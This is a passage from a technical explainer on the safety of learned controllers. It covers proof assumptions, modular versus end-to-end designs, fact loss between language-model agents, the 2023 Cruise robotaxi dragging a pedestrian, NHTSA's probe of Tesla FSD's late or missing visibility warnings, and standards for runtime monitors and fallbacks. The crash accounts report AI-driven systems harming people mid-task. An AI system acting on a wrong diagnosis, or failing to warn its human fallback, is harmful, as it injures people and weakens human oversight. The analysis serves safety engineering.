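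Elsewhere, the match between surrogate and camera has to be tested statistically, and a test without failures doesn't rule out later ones. Even if all 2,487 images in the colour braking test had stayed within some error bound, about one image in 830 could still exceed it, and a full braking run uses up to 238 images. The test images also came from only 50 drives, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent images.

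Errors in the model of the machine can matter as much. If a wet road halves the available braking, the car needs about 50 m instead of 25 m to stop from 20 m/s, and many of the cells proved safe become unrecoverable. The controller's timing can also change the result. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved that a controller brings a pendulum into its target range when it updates the motor every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool modeled continuous updates and found a run that misses the target.

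Engineers can protect a proof against such errors by treating uncertain quantities as disturbances. For example, they can require the proof to hold for any actuator strength from 90% to 110% of the specified value. Doyle's controller, which becomes unstable when the actuator is just over 1% too strong, would fail that test. But wider ranges loosen the bounds, so the program will leave more cases unresolved.

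A false assumption is most dangerous when data from the running machine appear to confirm it. In the interval example, a program that tracks the link between position and action can prove that the machine never leaves ±0.1. Suppose the sensor then begins to drift by 0.01 per step. The proof is still valid for its model, but from the third step the sensor error exceeds the assumed limit of 0.02, and the machine eventually leaves the safe region. An engineer who compared the readings with the model would find no reason to doubt it, because they match the readings that a harmless push allowed by the proof would produce.

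If the engineer had included a possible drift of 0.01 per step in the model, the program would have computed a range that widens at every step and reaches the limit at step 98. It could have proved the machine safe only up to that point.

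## Single networks compared with modular controllers, with evidence from vehicle failures

Safety filters and most proofs need an estimate of the machine's state, but not every controller produces one. In a modular controller, one program finds objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will move, and a third plans a path. Each passes its result to the next in a fixed format, called an interface. An end-to-end policy is a single network that turns sensor readings directly into actions. Modules are often neural networks too, but their intermediate results have a defined meaning that an engineer can check.

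### What an explicit estimate allows

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and a perception module estimates the distance ten times a second. Each estimate should be about 2 m shorter than the last. If the estimate drops from 40 m to 31 m in one step, the implied closing speed is 90 m/s, so a simple program can reject the value. The program could also reject it if radar measured 38 m. An end-to-end policy outputs only a braking command, so there is no distance estimate to compare with the radar reading, and these checks would not detect an error if the command is of an ordinary size.

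These comparisons have the limits of any residual test, and a second sensor helps only if it fails independently of the first.

An engineer can also get the estimate from a separate estimator that runs beside an end-to-end policy and is connected to a monitor or a safety filter. This makes most of the same checks possible. However, a separate estimator does not show which feature of the image led the policy to its action, so it helps less in diagnosing a mistake.

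Engineers can also replace modules one at a time, though a new version may not work well with the rest of the system. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, upgraded the skill modules of a simulated robot over six rounds. When new versions went straight into use, the rate of unsafe activations reached 60% by the last round. Staged checks kept the rate at zero but lowered task success from 72.9% to 67.4%. One check, which ran the new version alongside the old one without letting it control the robot, exposed faults that isolated tests had missed.

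### What an interface leaves out

Suppose a perception module computes a 97% probability that an object on the road is a plastic bag and a 3% probability that it is a crouching child. If the interface carries only the most likely label, the planner receives "plastic bag" and drives on. With the earlier losses of 1 for a stop and 10,000 for a failure, driving on has an expected loss of 300.

Passing on the probabilities solves this problem, but only for distinctions the designer thought to include. An interface that describes pedestrians by position and velocity has no field for the fact that one of them is looking at a phone. If Z is what the interface carries, X the sensor data it comes from and Y a safety label, then

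I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I is mutual information, the measure that Kim and colleagues used to compare cameras. Later modules cannot recover from Z what the interface has dropped. A single network can learn to use the phone as a cue if doing so improves its training score. But it may also learn to ignore a cue that matters only in rare accidents, because that cue hardly affects the score.

Errors also accumulate across modules. If four modules in a chain are each right 99% of the time and fail independently, all four are right about 96% of the time. The consequences can be worse if engineers developed the planner with correct positions, because it may respond badly to wrong ones. A planner that keeps a wide margin can make the consequences milder.

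Modular controllers that compute an explicit state estimate can also be fragile. Doyle's LQG controller is one example, with a filter that passes its state estimate to a separate control rule.

Developers can restore some checks by giving a single network auxiliary outputs, such as the distance to the car ahead, and training them on labelled data. A monitor can then compare that distance with radar. But the network may compute the distance correctly and still output the wrong braking command, because nothing forces the command to be consistent with the distance. Auxiliary outputs can also fail when the policy encounters situations outside its training data, as the digit count did in the button-typing task of Mark and colleagues.

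### Facts lost between language-model agents

Li and Wang (2026), in *Governance at the Boundary*, measured how often information disappears between the parts of a divided system. Their agents were language models that checked bank customers for identity problems and money laundering. They compared a single agent, a three-stage pipeline for intake, research and decision, and a coordinator that assigned work to subagents. Each part of the divided systems received only a written summary from the one before it, not the underlying records.

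The table shows how many relevant facts were lost after an agent discovered them, in tasks where a fact had to cross two boundaries in the divided designs.

| Design | Qwen2.5-32B | gpt-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0 of 16 | 0 of 27 |
| Pipeline | 9 of 16 (56%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Coordinator with subagents | 22 of 26 (85%) | 1 of 18 (6%) |

With Qwen2.5-32B, the coordinator design found more facts than the single agent, but only 4 of its 26 remained after the handoffs. Losing warning signs led the system to miss a referral for a suspicious case, and losing facts that would have cleared the customer led it to refer a case needlessly.

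The single agent's loss rate is zero by definition, since it has no boundary at which to lose a fact. This does not show that the agent used the facts well, and only 8 of the 596 main runs met all the criteria for success. The counts are small, and the designs with loss rates of 3% and 6% each lost only one fact. The test looked for particular strings in the summaries, so it may have counted some reworded facts as lost.

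The percentages do not carry over to physical control. A perception module sends numbers in a fixed format many times a second, so it has no step in which a distance could be dropped as unimportant. For agents, Li and Wang similarly recommend specifying what every handoff must contain. But a fixed format always loses information it has no field for, and improving the module does not fix this. In both settings, the part that acts may lack a fact that another part had, and each part can appear to work correctly when an engineer tests it alone.

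### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath, and she was severely injured. Cruise (2024) published a law firm's report on the crash, but that report did not cover vehicle safety, so the technical evidence comes from an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, also commissioned on Cruise's behalf. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into a timeline.

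| Time from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian enters the crossing in clear view of the taxi |
| −2.9 s | The other car hits her |
| −2.0 s | The taxi's software loses its steady track of her |
| −0.78 s | She enters the taxi's lane, about 6.6 m ahead |
| −0.25 s | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h, and the software classifies the collision as a side impact |
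| 1.78 s | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi |
| 8.8 s | The taxi comes to rest after dragging her about 6 m |

According to Exponent, the Cruise robotaxi would have avoided the impact if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports Exponent's finding that the taxi had accurately detected and tracked her. That finding fits the period before the other car hit her, but in the last two seconds the software recognised her only intermittently.

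After the impact, the hidden fact was her position under the taxi. The taxi's body blocked much of the lidar's view of her, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. The part of the system that chose the next manoeuvre acted without this evidence, even though the sensors had recorded it.

No alarm linked the collision to the pedestrian who had just disappeared from tracking. Koopman argues that these two events together should have kept the taxi still until remote staff approved further movement. The wheel-slip alarm did work, but only four seconds after the taxi had started to drag her. Without it, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 m.

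The taxi was stationary for only about a twentieth of a second, too short for any person to intervene. Remote staff had a video connection within five seconds of the impact, but the taxi was already pulling over by then. Nothing outside the taxi forced it to move before someone had looked at the video, so the lack of time was due to how its response was designed.

The modular design explains part of this failure. The choice to pull over depended on the collision label, "side impact", which included no information about the missing pedestrian. A map error also contributed. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Cruise recalled software affecting 950 vehicles because the collision detection subsystem could make a vehicle pull over when it should stay still.

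The same design also made the mistake easy to find afterwards, because the software recorded an explicit label that investigators could compare with the video. A program could have made a similar comparison at the time, but the system had no effective check that did so. A single network might have used the image of the legs directly, or it might also have pulled over if its training data contained no such accident.

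### Tesla's warnings in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver is the fallback controller. FSD senses the road with cameras alone. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system to identify when poor visibility impairs the cameras.

NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's FSD in October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the notice opening the upgraded investigation, covers about 3.2 million vehicles and lists nine crashes, one fatal. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or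 never detected it.

Although the vehicle ahead was hidden, a monitor could have detected the poor visibility, because an image full of glare looks different from a clear one even when it contains no trace of the car in front. The monitor could therefore have signaled that the driver should take over without detecting the other car, whereas in the drifting-sensor example it had nothing to detect.

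NHTSA has not published how many seconds of warning the drivers had. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 m/s² needs 45 + 56 = 101 m to stop. To avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, the driver therefore needs a warning at least 3.4 seconds before the car would reach it. A warning one second before impact could reduce the speed only if the driver reacted unusually fast.

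The warning must also get the driver's attention. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene. NHTSA asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for the alarm thresholds of two learned visibility detectors and their counts of missed detections and false alarms. It also asks whether updates that reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility made the system miss more real cases. These questions address the same trade-off as the tests of robot monitors, but NHTSA has published no answers, so it is unclear whether Tesla accepted more missed detections to get fewer false alarms.

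Tesla began to develop an update to the detection system in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes Tesla's public claim that a newer method, which uses the cameras' direct photon counts, eliminates the degradation from glare. In March 2026, the agency did not know which vehicles had the updated detection system and was concerned that this version also failed to warn drivers properly.

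The investigation appears to be still open in early December 2026, with no recall. Sriram and Shepardson reported for Reuters that NHTSA must complete the current stage before it can seek one. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the questions, including those on alert design, the timing of warnings before each crash and false braking. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents.

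A separate detection system was supposed to trigger the alarms and failed to, so end-to-end learning does not explain their absence, whichever software version was running. Tesla moved city driving to an end-to-end network with version 12, which most customers received in 2024, so the fatal crash in 2023 probably involved an earlier design. NHTSA has asked for the software version in each crash.

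The choice of sensors may matter more than the choice between a modular controller and a single network. Radar works in glare and fog and could have given either kind of controller an independent measurement of the distance to the vehicle ahead. NHTSA has asked for all material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The document's contents are not public.

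### What two accidents can show about architecture

These cases cannot show which architecture fails more often. Both became prominent because something went wrong, and neither has a comparable record of the dangerous situations its design handled well. The two systems also differ in their sensors, their supervision and the roads they use. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from searching uniformly for relevant crashes, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting.

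The cases do show that a separate module for recognising trouble is not enough. Cruise's collision detector gave the wrong diagnosis, and Tesla's visibility detector gave no warning or gave it too late.

### Robots that carry on after a failed step

Vision-language-action policies can also continue after a failure, like the robot that made the placing motion with an empty gripper. *What Training Robot Policies Taught Me About Emergent Capabilities and Control*, by a graduate student at the University of Toronto, describes another example, in which a simulated humanoid carried a box to the garage and then left without putting it down.

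The student attributes this to the policy having no record of its place in the task. When the policy replanned at every step and averaged its overlapping predictions, it sometimes treated an open door as closed while walking through it, and collided with the door. Executing 50 actions, about two seconds of movement, before each new observation raised navigation success from roughly 30% to 100%. Another explanation for the improvement, from the theory of action chunking, is that the policy had fewer chances to react badly.

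The same policy also sometimes recovered from a missed grasp by backing up, changing its position and trying again, although no demonstration contained such a retry. The essay does not report how often this worked, and the team's competition score was only 1.78%, so this behavior is weak evidence about better policies. Nobody designed or tested the recovery, so an engineer could not rely on it.

A modular task planner can require a check after each step. For example, if the gripper's fingers close completely, the robot is not holding a box, and the planner can have it repeat the grasp instead of walking to the garage. Engineers can add the same check outside a single network if they know what each step should achieve and a sensor can measure it.

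### What standards require of monitors and fallbacks

Four documents are especially relevant to learned controllers. Each focuses on the development process, the evidence for safety or the design of the running system.

| Document | Scope | Monitoring | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that are hazardous without any component being faulty | Developers must look for conditions that trigger hazards and continue to monitor vehicles in use | Options include restricting the function or handing control to the driver |
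| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | Covers safety measures during operation as well as in development | Covers protective measures in the surrounding system, such as redundancy |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products that operate without human supervision | Developers must track measurements that could disprove their safety argument | The argument must cover degraded operation and the response to failures |
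| ASTM F3269 | Aircraft with functions too complex to assure by conventional means | A trusted monitor checks the complex function during operation | A switch hands control to a trusted recovery function |

Of the four, ASTM F3269 is the most specific about the running system. Its design closely resembles Simplex, with a monitor and a recovery function around the complex part, which may be a single network. The other three leave more of the design to the developer. None of the four sets one warning time for every machine, so engineers have to calculate how long their own fallback needs.

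ISO 21448 fits both vehicle cases because it covers hazards that arise without a fault. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault in the Cruise taxi, and a camera facing the sun can be working as designed. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, which matters when the driver is the fallback. In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla about public statements that might lead drivers to expect too much, including Elon Musk's post that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

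UL 4600 applies more directly to a driverless taxi than to FSD, because it covers products without a supervising driver. It emphasizes evidence from operation and requires developers to revise their safety argument when an accident contradicts it, though this would not by itself have stopped the Cruise taxi.

The taxi's pull-over was meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", a term from the vocabulary standard SAE J3016. As Koopman points out, the term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily the safest one available. The taxi had already stopped before the manoeuvre began, so a useful fallback requirement would have had to specify when it could move again.
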